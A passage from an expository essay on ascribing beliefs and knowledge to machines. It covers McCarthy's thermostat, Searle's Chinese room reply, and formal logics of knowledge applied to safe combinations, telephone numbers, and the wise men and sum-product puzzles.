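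McCarthy also asked what to say if someone cuts the wires from a thermostat to its furnace. He still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since this might help someone repair it. A structural definition has a clear advantage here, because the thermostat's internal states still follow the temperature even though the heat no longer responds to anything it does. McCarthy's "excuse" for saying so was that people may describe the thing as a broken control system instead of a collection of parts.

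McCarthy's own house provided a more complicated case. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and a third controlled the furnace that heated the water. When it became too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the flow, but a valve was stuck. The household shut everything down until the house was cool, then let both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do the same, but McCarthy saw no reason to say it knew that it had failed to turn off the flow. He wanted a system that would know this and report it.

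This case is weak evidence for the value of ascribing beliefs, because both guesses about false beliefs were wrong and a plumber found the fault in a valve. It better illustrates how much an ascription can leave out. "Tried but couldn't" describes the failure well without implying that anything in the system knew about it.

### Beliefs for a program whose listing is known

McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs even to a program whose complete listing is available. Two have already come up: the program's present state is usually hidden, and a simulation may be too slow or lack facts about the environment. He added four more:

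- Ascribed beliefs may yield general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so someone can often trace a fault to a false belief and then look only for where the program stores it.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

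McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological, but only the hidden state and the missing facts about the environment concern access to information. Slow simulation is a problem of speed, and the four reasons in the list would apply even to someone who could see every state at every moment. Reasons of convenience, however good, do not show that someone has facts he could not express without mental concepts, so they do not establish McCarthy's claim that epistemological adequacy requires those concepts.

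McCarthy compared beliefs with the levels of description that engineers use. A programmer can ignore the transistors in a computer because the higher-level facts completely determine what the program will do. But knowing all of a person's beliefs and goals would not be enough to fully predict their behaviour, so describing people this way gives up some precision in order to use facts that can be obtained.

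His best case for access is a program that plans trips. It must ascribe knowledge to travel agents and reservation computers, and perhaps a passive kind of knowledge to books. The better it interprets the information they give it, the less it has to know about how they store it.

### Searle's objection

The thermostat example is well known largely because the American philosopher John Searle attacked it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself in a room, following English rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. He answers questions as well as a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that the critics' reasoning would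 also make stomachs and livers count as minds. At this point he quoted McCarthy's sentence about thermostats.

Searle held that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that any theory denying this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. But he also listed what a thermostat, the "hunk of metal on the wall", would need in order to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need content and conditions under which they were satisfied, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. If thermostats qualified, he wrote, the mind would be everywhere, and AI could not explain how minds differ from livers.

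Searle also insisted that the difference between mental and non-mental things must be intrinsic to them. Otherwise an observer could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. In his view, people say metaphorically that a door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes. He would ascribe a mind to a robot that behaved like a person until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He and McCarthy disagree most sharply on this point, because McCarthy gave six reasons for continuing to ascribe beliefs to a machine whose program is known.

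McCarthy replied in the same issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The April 1980 draft of his reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, calls Searle's dismissal of the thermostat a misunderstanding. McCarthy had never meant that all machinery, including telephones and light switches, has beliefs. He considered the concept of belief useful only when someone's knowledge of a system "can best be expressed" by ascribing beliefs that satisfy suitable axioms, as is sometimes the case with thermostats. For example, a child can learn that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system to count sets with at most one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be a poor one. His *Psychology Today* draft compares the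 thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero.

McCarthy called the man in the Chinese room Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll, after Stevenson's characters. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if other conditions for understanding are met. Similarly, a computer executes only its own machine language, while a program running on it executes instructions in another language.

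McCarthy was right that Searle had exaggerated his claim. In a footnote to the 1979 paper, McCarthy had even observed that cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to credit with beliefs. But his reply partly concedes Searle's central complaint. If thermostats are only "sometimes" believers, depending on whose knowledge someone wants to express, then the distinction does depend partly on the observer. The criteria limit what the observer can ascribe, but they do not make belief intrinsic.

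Searle also had some basis for taking McCarthy to mean belief in the ordinary sense. McCarthy's 1979 paper called ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If Mary believes the room is too cold, she may fetch a sweater, and she may change her mind if she learns that her thermometer is broken. Saying that a thermostat believes the same thing implies little more than that it will call for heat. The thermostat therefore looks like a doubtful case by McCarthy's own definition.

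Searle returned to the subject in *Minds, Brains and Science*, where he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. Searle told this as a joke about exaggerated claims for computers. The curiosities website Futility Closet reprinted the passage as *Hot Air* (2024).

In a later passage that Akman quotes, Searle extended the charge of observer-dependence from minds to programs. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of its molecules matched the program's structure. According to Akman, McDermott replied that small changes in a computer's state should make little difference to its output, and that Searle would have to show that his description of the wall meets this condition. Searle's description has the same defect as the description of the lamp as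 believing in Waterloo. Someone can construct a match at will if it only has to fit what happened, but additional requirements make this much harder.

### Criteria instead of a general stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended ascribing beliefs to machines in "Intentional Systems" (1971). McCarthy described three stances that Dennett distinguished. The *physical stance* explains a system by its parts and the laws they obey. The *design stance* explains it by its purpose. For example, people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits. The *intentional stance* explains a system by its beliefs and goals. McCarthy noted that repairing a broken alarm clock requires the physical stance, as did repairing his valve.

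McCarthy regarded Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities as very similar to his own. But in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he wrote that he emphasised criteria for ascribing a particular quality to a particular machine, rather than the general claim that people may ascribe such qualities. This difference affects what each would say about the chess programs Dennett discussed, which McCarthy thought had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program of the time could represent the idea that Black has a weak pawn and White may be able to cramp him by putting pressure on it. McCarthy thought this explained many of their weaknesses.

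He also distinguished believing a law of logic from using it. Many programs could infer q from p and "if p then q". To believe the rule, a program would need a language for sentences about sentences and the ability to reason about what the rule allows it to do. The distinction matters to a programmer who has to build in that ability, though it may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict the program's next move.

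### Ascriptionism

In *Ascriptionism*, an unpublished draft of December 1983, McCarthy took the more radical view that things have mental qualities only in the sense that someone can usefully ascribe those qualities to them. On this view, belief is not an intrinsic property. He rejected the search for a definition of the form "P believes p if and only if ...", which he thought led to pedantic arguments about borderline cases. He argued that researchers should instead study how belief, desire and intention are related in common situations, where almost everyone agrees.

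McCarthy's example was a child who says of his dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has no definition of belief and only a limited idea of what dogs think. He could report what the dog saw or predict what it will do, but ascribing a belief to it covers more of his experience than either. It also lets him use what McCarthy called the principle of rationality, that the dog does what it thinks will achieve its goals. McCarthy doubted that the child follows a fixed rule for ascribing beliefs. Whether the child ascribes one may depend on how the question comes up, in ways the child would later agree are irrelevant.

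The draft also changes the status of the thermostat. In 1979 McCarthy distinguished legitimate ascriptions from useful ones, so he could call the thermostat's beliefs legitimate while admitting that nobody needed to ascribe them. If a thing has beliefs only to the extent that ascribing them is useful, the thermostat hardly has any, except perhaps when a child is holding a candle. The draft also advises researchers not to dwell on limiting cases of this kind. McCarthy could still use the thermostat as he had used the number one, as a simple case that a theory should cover, as long as he did not also use it to decide what belief is.

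McCarthy compared the child to a physicist who ascribes momentum to a body because the concept helps him make sense of what he observes. The comparison supports the usefulness of ascribing beliefs better than it supports ascriptionism, because most physicists would say that a rolling ball has momentum whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. If belief is like momentum in that respect, the dog's belief about the bone is as much a fact about the dog as its speed is, and the usefulness of ascribing the belief is only evidence that the dog has it.

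## Knowing a safe's combination or a telephone number

The child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in his left hand knows where the bone is. People also ascribe knowledge they do not share. Everyone in an office may know that Pat knows the combination of the safe, although only Pat knows the combination itself.

A colleague in this position cannot write down the combination Pat knows. If the combination is three two-digit numbers, a sentence covering every possibility would have to list a million alternatives. To meet the expressive requirement, a formalism needs a short way to state that Pat knows the combination, because Pat's colleagues know this fact and use it to decide whom to ask.

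A formal description of a mind also needs to represent knowledge of the combination to explain who can open the safe. Under the 1969 definition of "can", if the boundary between a person and the environment is drawn at the nerves, everyone with working hands can open the safe, even without knowing the combination. In his 1977 lecture, McCarthy stood by the 1969 treatment of ability but called it only metaphysically adequate, because it could not express what people know about ability. He added that nobody had yet properly formalised the kind of "can" that depends on knowledge.

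### A function for each kind of knowledge

McCarthy and Hayes had made a start in 1969. Their rule for a combination safe was that if a person at the safe dials its combination, the safe opens. The rule holds even for people who have no idea what to dial. To exclude them, McCarthy and Hayes introduced a function, idea-of-combination(p,sf,s), which gives what person p takes the combination of safe sf to be in situation s. They assumed that a person can always dial his own idea of the combination. The statement that p knows the combination then becomes an equation:

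idea-of-combination(p,sf,s) = combination(sf)

With this equation, a program can conclude that the safe will open if p dials what he has in mind. Neither the program nor its user needs to know the digits, so for this one fact the notation meets both the expressive and the availability requirements.

The drawback is that every kind of knowledge needs its own function. Telephone calls need idea-of-phone-number, and birthdays and addresses would each need another. The notation doesn't connect these functions, so a programmer has to state separately for each one that people know what they have just read.

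The equation also leaves out some of what a describer may know. The function has a single value, so it cannot represent Pat's hesitation between two combinations. The equation is true whether Pat knows the combination or has guessed it correctly, though Pat would have no reason to rely on a guess.

### Replacing equals by equals

The obvious remedy is a single predicate, knows(p,x), for every kind of knowledge. McCarthy explained in 1977 why this fails. Suppose that two safes happen to have the same combination, 45-25-17. The following argument is then valid in first-order logic, which allows anyone to replace a term by an equal term:

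1. knows(pat, combination(safe1))
2. combination(safe1) = combination(safe2)
3. Therefore, knows(pat, combination(safe2))

But Pat may never have heard of the second safe. The argument fails because combination(safe1) stands only for the string of digits, so the first line relates Pat to 45-25-17 without specifying which safe she connects it with.

Telephone numbers raise the same problem. If Mike and Mary share a telephone and Pat dialled Mike's number, then Pat also dialled Mary's number. But if Pat knows Mike's number, it does not follow that she knows Mary's.

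The 1969 function avoids this mistake because it applies to the safe and not to the digits. Pat's idea of the second safe's combination is a separate value, which may be undefined even if the two combinations are equal. But the mistake can still occur with the safes. Suppose the first safe once belonged to Pat's grandfather and she does not know this. "Safe1" and "the grandfather's safe" are then equal terms, so the 1969 notation implies that she knows the combination of her grandfather's safe, even though she would say she didn't if asked.

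Bertrand Russell's 1905 example of George IV shows that the problem extends beyond numbers and knowledge. Walter Scott had published the novel *Waverley* anonymously, and the king wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Replacing "the author of *Waverley*" with "Scott" would imply that the king wished to know whether Scott was Scott.

The German logician Gottlob Frege first posed this puzzle in 1892, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*. Frege proposed that a phrase can stand for different things in different places. The phrase "Mike's telephone number" stands for the number itself when it follows "dialled", but when it follows "knows" it stands for a concept of the number, which Frege called the phrase's *sense*.

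By the 1970s the most popular solution was to treat "Pat knows" as a *modal operator*, which doesn't allow equal terms to replace each other in the statement it applies to. McCarthy objected that AI would also need such operators for belief, wanting and necessity, all in one system, and that it would become extremely complex to define what the system's sentences mean.

### Concepts as objects

McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, left the logic unchanged and added concepts to the objects that its sentences describe. He used capital letters for concepts and small letters for the things themselves:

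- mike is Mike, and Mike is the concept of Mike.
- telephone takes a person to his number, and Telephone takes a concept of a person to a concept of his number.
- denot takes a concept to the thing it denotes. For example, denot Mike = mike, and denot Telephone Mike = telephone mike.
- Know(Pat, Telephone Mike) is the proposition that Pat knows Mike's number. To assert it, one writes "true" in front of it.

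The facts about the shared telephone are now these:

true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)

telephone mary = telephone mike

The second line still allows telephone mary to replace telephone mike, but the first line does not because it contains the concept Telephone Mike rather than telephone mike. Concluding that Pat knows Mary's number would require Telephone Mary = Telephone Mike, which is false because the concepts differ even though they denote the same number. The conclusion would follow if Pat also knew that Mike and Mary had the same number, given suitable axioms about knowledge.

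The same method works for the grandfather's safe and for George IV, since each example involves two concepts of one thing. It also lets someone describing a mind state more than he can easily find out. If he watches Pat dial the shared number, he can't tell whether she knows it as Mike's, as Mary's or as both. He would have to ask her, or watch what she does when she needs to reach Mary.

A single function, Know, replaces the separate functions of 1969, and it can apply to its own results. McCarthy wrote K(P,Q) for the proposition that P knows *that* Q is true. The sentence "true K(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike))" asserts that Joe knows that Pat knows Mike's number. It does not imply that Joe, like Pat's colleagues at the office, knows the number himself. This nesting works only because Know(Pat, Telephone Mike) is a proposition. If it were a truth value, as an ordinary logical formula is,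 Joe would have to know either every true statement or none, since there are only two truth values.

### What counts as an answer

McCarthy still had to explain what a person must know to know a number. Pat knows that Mike's number is Mike's number, but this doesn't mean that Pat knows the number. He proposed that P knows X when, for some constant A, P knows that X equals A. A *constant* here is a concept that people would accept as an answer, such as "333-3333" but not "the number that Mary has". For objects such as numbers, McCarthy also used a function that maps each object to a *standard concept* of it.

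Standard concepts let a describer separate his own way of identifying something from the agent's. McCarthy's example was the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who knew of six planets, while astronomers in 1979 counted nine. Kepler knew that nine is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). He therefore knew, of the number that is in fact the number of planets, that it is composite. McCarthy's notation lets a describer state this and also deny that Kepler knew that the number of planets is composite. Because six is composite too, Kepler's belief that the number of planets was composite was true by luck, so the denial is correct only if knowledge is more than true belief.

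McCarthy left open what concepts are and when two of them are the same. How this is settled affects what a person is said to know. If a proposition and its double negation are the same concept, anyone who knows one knows the other. If all logically equivalent propositions are the same concept, anyone who knows one trivial truth of logic knows every truth of logic. Finer distinctions between concepts avoid this result, but then even simple inferences need their own axioms.

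McCarthy did not provide a full set of axioms. He reported a proof of about 15 steps that Joe will know Mike's number, based on some axioms he had considered and the premises that Pat knows the number and wants Joe to know it. He had only partly worked out a version in which Joe first asks for the number, and he was not satisfied with it. So the 1979 paper covers much of how to state who knows what, but much less of how to explain what people can do as a result.

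### The same number in every compatible world

Robert C. Moore, a researcher at SRI International in California, wanted planning programs to check whether an agent has the information a plan requires, and to work out how it could get what is missing (Moore 1985, *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*). Most planning programs of the time assumed that the agent already knew everything relevant to its problem. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues 1985), the final report of a three-year SRI project, reprinted the paper and summarised its main thesis, that to have the knowledge an action requires is to know what action to take. Someone may know that he has to dial Smith's number but not know whether that means dialling 221-1111 or 221-1112.

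Moore used the possible-worlds analysis. On his account, Pat knows the combination when there is some string of digits that opens the safe in every world compatible with what she knows. If she knows only that the safe has a combination, the order of "some" and "every" is reversed. In every compatible world there is some string that opens the safe, but the string may differ from world to world.

A string such as "45-25-17" must mean the same in all the possible worlds. Philosophers call such an expression a *rigid designator*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines as one that designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else. The description "the combination of safe 1" is not rigid.

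The two safes no longer cause trouble. Suppose that two worlds are compatible with what Pat knows:

| World | Combination of safe 1 | Combination of safe 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the actual world) | 45-25-17 | 45-25-17 |
| 2 | 45-25-17 | 08-30-62 |

Pat knows the first combination, because the first column has the same entry in both rows. She does not know the second. The combinations are equal in the actual world, but one could replace the other inside "Pat knows" only if they were also equal in world 2.

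### Reading the combination and opening the safe

Moore pointed out that any normal person is physically able to dial the right numbers, but that it would be highly misleading to claim that someone could open a safe in this way without knowing the combination. Someone who has the combination on a piece of paper, however, can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. In terms of compatible worlds, the reasoning goes like this:

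1. Before Pat reads the paper, the combination differs from one compatible world to another. "Dialling the combination" is therefore a different action in different worlds, and she does not know which action it is.
2. She knows that the digits on the paper are the combination. In each compatible world, the paper and the safe therefore match.
3. When she reads 45-25-17, she can rule out every world in which the paper has other digits on it. By step 2, the combination is 45-25-17 in all the worlds that remain.
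4. "Dialling the combination" is now the same action in every compatible world. Since she also knows that this action opens the safe, she can open it.

Pat can go through this reasoning before she looks at the paper. Whatever the digits are, she will know the combination after reading them, so she already knows that her plan will work. A colleague who knows about the paper can reach the same conclusion without seeing the digits. Step 2 is essential because if Pat took the digits for part of a telephone number, she could read them and still not know how to open the safe.

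Moore treated scientific tests in the same way. Litmus paper turns red in an acid and blue in an alkaline solution. To learn whether a solution is acidic or alkaline, an experimenter must know that the test took place, what colour the paper now is, and how the colour depends on the solution. Someone who walks in and sees red paper on a table learns only the colour. Moore wanted the experimenter's new knowledge to follow from general principles, because a rule stating it directly would just stipulate which actions count as tests. Moore's approach has an advantage here over the 1969 method, which would need a separate function for acidity and accompanying rules.

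In their summary, Moore and his colleagues extended the analysis to complex plans by treating a plan as a description of a sequence of actions. An agent knows enough to carry out the plan if he knows which sequence it describes. This explains why someone who plans to take an umbrella if it is raining, and a hat otherwise, has to find out whether it is raining. Moore's earlier work needed a separate rule for such cases. But an agent cannot always know the whole sequence at the start. Pat does not know which sequence "read the paper, then dial the combination" describes until she reads the paper. The condition therefore has to apply one step at a time, so that she needs to know each action only by the time she must perform it.

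Moore's later paper also rejects a principle from an earlier version of the theory, presented in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1977). The axioms of that version, as listed in course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003), imply that people who do not know something always know that they do not know it. But if someone changed the combination last night and Pat hasn't heard, she no longer knows it, though she thinks she does. Under the 1977 axioms, she would realise that she had to ask.

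Moore kept logical omniscience as a simplification, although he acknowledged that real people fall short of it. Suppose the piece of paper has a puzzle on it instead: "The combination is the two prime factors of 8,633, smaller first." Arithmetic is the same in every world, so the combination is 89-97 in every world compatible with what the reader knows. On Moore's theory, she therefore knows the combination as soon as she has read the puzzle. In reality, she would need a few minutes to factor 8,633 and might never factor a number with several hundred digits. McCarthy's notation does not have this consequence, because "the prime factors of 8,633" is not a constant and his logic alone does not imply that the reader knows what they are. However, the notation also doesn't imply that she can work out the easy cases.

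### Knowing who, knowing how and recognising a face

Both methods work best for numbers because digits are a standard way to give the answer. There is no standard way to say who a person is, and McCarthy wrote that it was "not obvious how to treat knowing a person". A guest who asks who the man by the window is may be satisfied with a name, while a detective who already has the name may want to know which man in the room it belongs to. In McCarthy's definition, the describer has to decide which concepts of a person count as constants, and the right choice seems to depend on why someone is asking.

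Moore's approach has a different difficulty with people. If proper names are rigid, "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same Roman orator, denote the same man in every world. It would follow that everyone knows that Cicero is Tully and knows who Cicero is. A describer can avoid this by denying that names are rigid in worlds compatible with someone's knowledge, but he then needs another way to decide when people in different worlds are the same person. McCarthy treated Cicero and Tully as two concepts.

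This is useful when someone fails to recognise a person. In an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, Ralph sees Bernard J. Ortcutt skulking about and concludes that he is a spy. He also sees Ortcutt on the beach, does not recognise him, and believes that the man on the beach is not a spy. McCarthy gave Ralph two concepts, P1 and P2, which both denote Ortcutt. Ralph believes that P1 is a spy and that P2 is not, and further sentences describe how he formed each concept. McCarthy admitted that this was a rather tenuous analysis of the sentence "Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy", but thought it adequate for predicting what Ralph will do. This is reasonable, since what Ralph does will depend on which concept he applies to the man in front of him.

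Knowing a face is harder to formalize than knowing a telephone number. One could add a function Face to McCarthy's notation and write "true Know(Pat, Face Mike)" to say that Pat knows what Mike looks like. Someone can know this without being able to describe Mike, just as he can know that Pat knows a number without knowing the number himself. But Pat has no constant for Mike's face that she could give Joe, as she could give him a number. Unless the axioms distinguish what people can put into words from what they cannot, the 15-step proof will also show that Joe will know Mike's face because Pat wants him to.

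Moore's definition also fits recognition badly. Pat may be unable to rule out from memory many faces slightly different from Mike's, so his face is not the same in every world compatible with what she knows. Yet she recognises him as soon as he walks in. She has an ability to respond correctly to the sight of him, which neither method analyses.

Knowing how is a similar case. McCarthy set it aside and formalised knowing what, which he considered more useful for AI. Moore assumed that anyone who knows a telephone number already has a general procedure for dialling. That assumption is safe for dialling a telephone but not for riding a unicycle. If riding is a single action, a beginner knows which action it is as well as an acrobat does. If it is a sequence of muscle movements, even the acrobat may not know the sequence. A describer can add a predicate that is true of the acrobat and false of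 the beginner, but this returns to the 1969 approach of McCarthy and Hayes, who added a separate expression for each kind of knowledge.

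## Three wise men who reason perfectly

In Moore's account of the safe, Pat draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows. McCarthy's favourite test for formal accounts of knowledge was a puzzle in which several people must reason this well and rely on one another to do so. A king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of three wise men. Each man can see the other two spots but not his own, and the king tells them all that at least one spot is white. He then asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their own spot. The first says he doesn't, and so does the second. The third says that his spot is white, and the puzzle is to explain how he knows.

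### From eight worlds to four

The three spots have eight possible combinations. Let WWB stand for the world in which the first two spots are white and the third is black. What the men hear rules out half of the eight:

| Worlds | What rules them out |
| --- | --- |
| BBB | The king's announcement |
| WBB | The first man's "no" |
| WWB, BWB | The second man's "no" |
| WWW, WBW, BWW, BBW | Nothing |

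In WBB, the first man would have seen two black spots and known that his own was white. So when he answers "no", the others learn that the second and third spots are not both black. If the third spot were black, the second man would see it, conclude that his own was white, and answer "yes". He answers "no", so the third spot is white, as it is in all four remaining worlds.

The third man could have reached this conclusion without seeing the others' spots. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* gives a variation in which the men sit in a row, all facing the same way, so the one in front sees neither of the others. If the king questions them from back to front, the man in front can still work out the colour of his own spot from the others' answers.

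Asking the men in turn gives the third an advantage, so McCarthy also used a version in which they all answer at once and the king repeats the question. The first round of "no" rules out the worlds with one white spot, and the second rules out those with two. This leaves only WWW, so all three men answer "yes" in the third round. In the traditional version, the king puts the question to nobody in particular, and after a while the wisest man answers. McCarthy declined to formalise that version because the wisest man would have to reason about how fast his colleagues think.

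A man's "no" rules out a world only if he would have answered "yes" in it, which requires him to draw the right conclusion from what he sees and hears. Predicting that he will answer "no" also requires being sure that he has no other source of information. Outsiders can rarely check either condition.

### Proving that someone does not know

McCarthy (1975), in *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle*, gave a 134-line, computer-checked proof that the third man knows his spot is white. He assumed the other two men's ignorance rather than proving it. One axiom states that the third man knows that the second does not know his own colour, and another states that the third knows that the second knows that the first does not know his. In a second memo, *Another Formalization of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975), he wrote that proving ignorance had turned out to be much harder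 than proving knowledge.

To prove that the first man knows something, one need only find a few facts he knows that imply it, regardless of what else he knows. Proving that he does not know his spot is white requires a possible world in which the spot is black and everything he knows is still true. A single overlooked fact, such as a mirror on the wall, can rule that world out.

McCarthy supplied the missing proof in *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (1981). He added a person and a time to the relation between worlds from the possible-worlds analysis, so that the worlds compatible with a man's knowledge can change as he hears answers. As with Pat and the combination, a man knows the colour of his spot if it is the same in all of these worlds. McCarthy also added an axiom for ignorance. Under this axiom, if the spots a man sees and the king's announcement allow his own spot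 to be a certain colour, then it is that colour in some world compatible with his knowledge. When the men hear an answer, they keep only the worlds in which the answer would have been the same.

The men also have to know these things jointly. Each knows what the king announced, knows that the others know it, knows that they know he knows it, and so on. McCarthy expressed this by adding a fictitious person who knows exactly what the three know jointly. His axioms gave every person a spot, so this one needed a spot too. McCarthy admitted that he had made the spot white, and made its color generally known, to repair a proof that the computer had rejected.

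The same paper treats a harder puzzle, which the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1969. Someone chooses two whole numbers from 2 to 99, possibly equal, and tells Mr S their sum and Mr P their product. Mr P says he does not know the numbers. Mr S replies that he knew this, and that he does not know them either. Mr P then says he now knows them, and Mr S says he does too.

The numbers are 4 and 13. Mr S has the sum 17. Every pair with that sum shares its product with another pair, so he can be sure that Mr P does not know the numbers. Mr P has the product 52, which comes from 4 and 13 or from 2 and 26. If the numbers were 2 and 26, Mr S would have the sum 28. He could not then have been sure that Mr P did not know them, because 5 and 23 also add up to 28 and Mr P would have recognised those from their product, 115. Mr P therefore rules out 2 and 26. Of the seven pairs with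 the sum 17, only 4 and 13 would have let Mr P find the answer at this point, so Mr S now knows it too.

All of this fails if Mr P might have seen one of the numbers, because Mr S couldn't then be sure that Mr P didn't know them. McCarthy's axioms therefore state that, at the start, Mr P knows only the product of the numbers and Mr S knows only their sum. There are 4,851 possible pairs (McCarthy's figure of 4,753 leaves out pairs of equal numbers), so he needed a general statement instead of a list. Such axioms are hard to get right even when a puzzle specifies everything. In a 1987 file of *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge*, McCarthy suspected that an earlier version of the axioms, by Ma Xiwen of Peking University, was inconsistent.

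Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, made statements of this kind part of the logic in "All I Know" (1990). An agent knows a sentence α if α is true in every world compatible with his knowledge. He *only knows* α if, in addition, every world in which α is true is compatible with his knowledge. Suppose the first wise man only knows that the other two spots are white and that at least one of the three is white. The compatible worlds are exactly WWW and BWW, so he does not know his own colour. If he knows these facts but may also know more, the set of compatible worlds might contain just WWW, so we cannot conclude that he does not know his colour.

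Only knowing does well on the expressive requirement, because one formula can state that α is everything relevant that an agent knows. To use it, however, the describer has to supply α. Someone with access to a program's knowledge can do this if the program stores it as sentences. The king can come close, since he arranged the room and chose what to announce, but an ordinary observer of ordinary people cannot.

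People still say "he doesn't know" all the time, usually because they assume that nothing unusual has happened. Kurt Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* shows why a reasoner needs an assumption like this. Konolige imagined a wise man who can never conclude that he doesn't know his colour, because he keeps thinking of new ways he might find it out. There might be a mirror, or his brother might have written the colour on a slip of paper, although no such slip exists. Someone who tries to prove that a person doesn't know something by listing possible sources of knowledge will have the same trouble unless he stops somewhere. Stopping is reasonable, but the proof is then only as reliable as his guess that he has missed nothing.

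### Why every consequence comes free

The men's perfect reasoning follows from the possible-worlds analysis. Suppose that a man knows p and also knows that if p, then q:

1. Since he knows p, p is true in every world compatible with what he knows.
2. Since he knows that if p, then q, this is also true in every one of those worlds.
3. In each of them, therefore, q is true.
4. By the definition of knowledge, he knows q.

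He can use q as a premise in the same way, so he knows the conclusion of every valid argument from what he knows, however long the argument is. He also knows every truth of logic, since these are true in all worlds. This is logical omniscience, and a formalism that defines knowledge as truth in all compatible worlds can avoid it only by changing what counts as a world or adding a further condition.

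To solve the puzzle, the third wise man must not only reason perfectly but also know that the second would have drawn the right conclusion, and that the second was counting on the first to do the same. McCarthy's draft *Formalisms for Reasoning About Knowledge* (1982) provides for this with a fictitious person called "any fool". Whatever any fool knows, everyone knows, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Any fool knows that each person who knows p and "if p, then q" also knows q.

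The draft also contains a longer version of the puzzle, in which forty husbands in Baghdad each know about every unfaithful wife but their own. The Caliph announces that there is too much infidelity and orders any man who discovers that his wife is unfaithful to behead her the next day. Nothing happens for 39 days, and on the fortieth all forty men behead their wives. Here the assumption of perfect reasoning has to hold about forty levels deep. The philosopher David Kaplan objected to McCarthy in 1980 that long chains of "he knows that she knows that he knows" are psychologically meaningless.

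Even at one level, perfect reasoning can be too much to assume. *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two computer programs about to play chess. One asks whether the other knows the rules and, when told that it does, infers that it also knows whether White can force a win. The second program agrees, so they see no reason to play. Their logic is correct if knowing something includes knowing all its consequences, because chess is finite and its rules determine whether White can force a win. But no computer could search through all the possible games.

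### A man who is not so wise

In Konolige's variation on the puzzle, which Moore and colleagues reprinted in their 1985 report, the first two men again say that they do not know. The third says that he does not know either, but would if the second man were wiser.

The third man sees two white spots, so he must decide between WWW and WWB. A perfect second man would say "no" in WWW and "yes" in WWB, so the third man could rule out WWB after hearing "no". But a second man who cannot work out what the first man's answer implies would say "no" in both worlds. If the third man knows this about his colleague, he learns nothing about his own spot from the second answer, even though both answers are the same as in the original puzzle.

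The third man could not have got this view from anything the second man says. All three spots are white, so the second man says "no" whether he is wise or not. To learn whether he is wise, the third man would need to have seen him on another occasion, such as one when the third spot was black. If the third man wrongly assumes that the second man reasons perfectly, he will conclude that his own spot is white even in WWB.

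Konolige described three ways in which a reasoner may miss a consequence:

- He may lack the time or memory, like the chess programs.
- He may lack a rule of inference, like a schoolchild who cannot solve x + a = b because he does not know that he may subtract the same quantity from both sides.
- He may leave relevant information out of consideration. The second wise man, for instance, may decide that what the first man thinks has nothing to do with the colour of his own spot.

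From outside, these failures can look exactly alike. The king hears "I don't know" in each case.

### Describing a limited reasoner

Levesque had proposed a remedy that requires no information about the individual. In "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief" (1984), he distinguished what someone actively holds true, their *explicit* beliefs, from everything that follows from it, their *implicit* beliefs. He kept possible worlds for implicit belief but used *situations* for explicit belief. In a situation, a sentence may be true, false, both or neither. Someone can therefore explicitly believe p, and believe that either p is false or q is true, without believing q. In a situation where p is both true and false, both of the believed sentences are true even if q is not.

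Levesque's logic is the same for everyone, so the describer has to find out only which explicit beliefs a person starts from. That helps with the availability requirement, but the logic does not guarantee some conclusions that people would easily reach. Suppose the first wise man saw two black spots. He would believe that at least one of the three spots was white and that the second and third were not. Anyone who understood the king would then conclude that his own spot was white, but this requires eliminating two alternatives, and Levesque's logic does not guarantee that he explicitly believes the result. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) makes the same kind of complaint about many logics of explicit belief. A person who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but these logics do not predict it.

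The opposite problem remains as well. Explicit believers still draw every conclusion that the weaker logic permits, however complicated the sentences are.

In "Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning" (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern let the describer fit the limits on reasoning to the person. They added a set of sentences of which the agent is *aware*, and counted him as explicitly believing a sentence if he implicitly believes it and is aware of it. The describer can choose any set. It may include "p and q" but not "q and p", since they noted that people do not always treat the two as the same.

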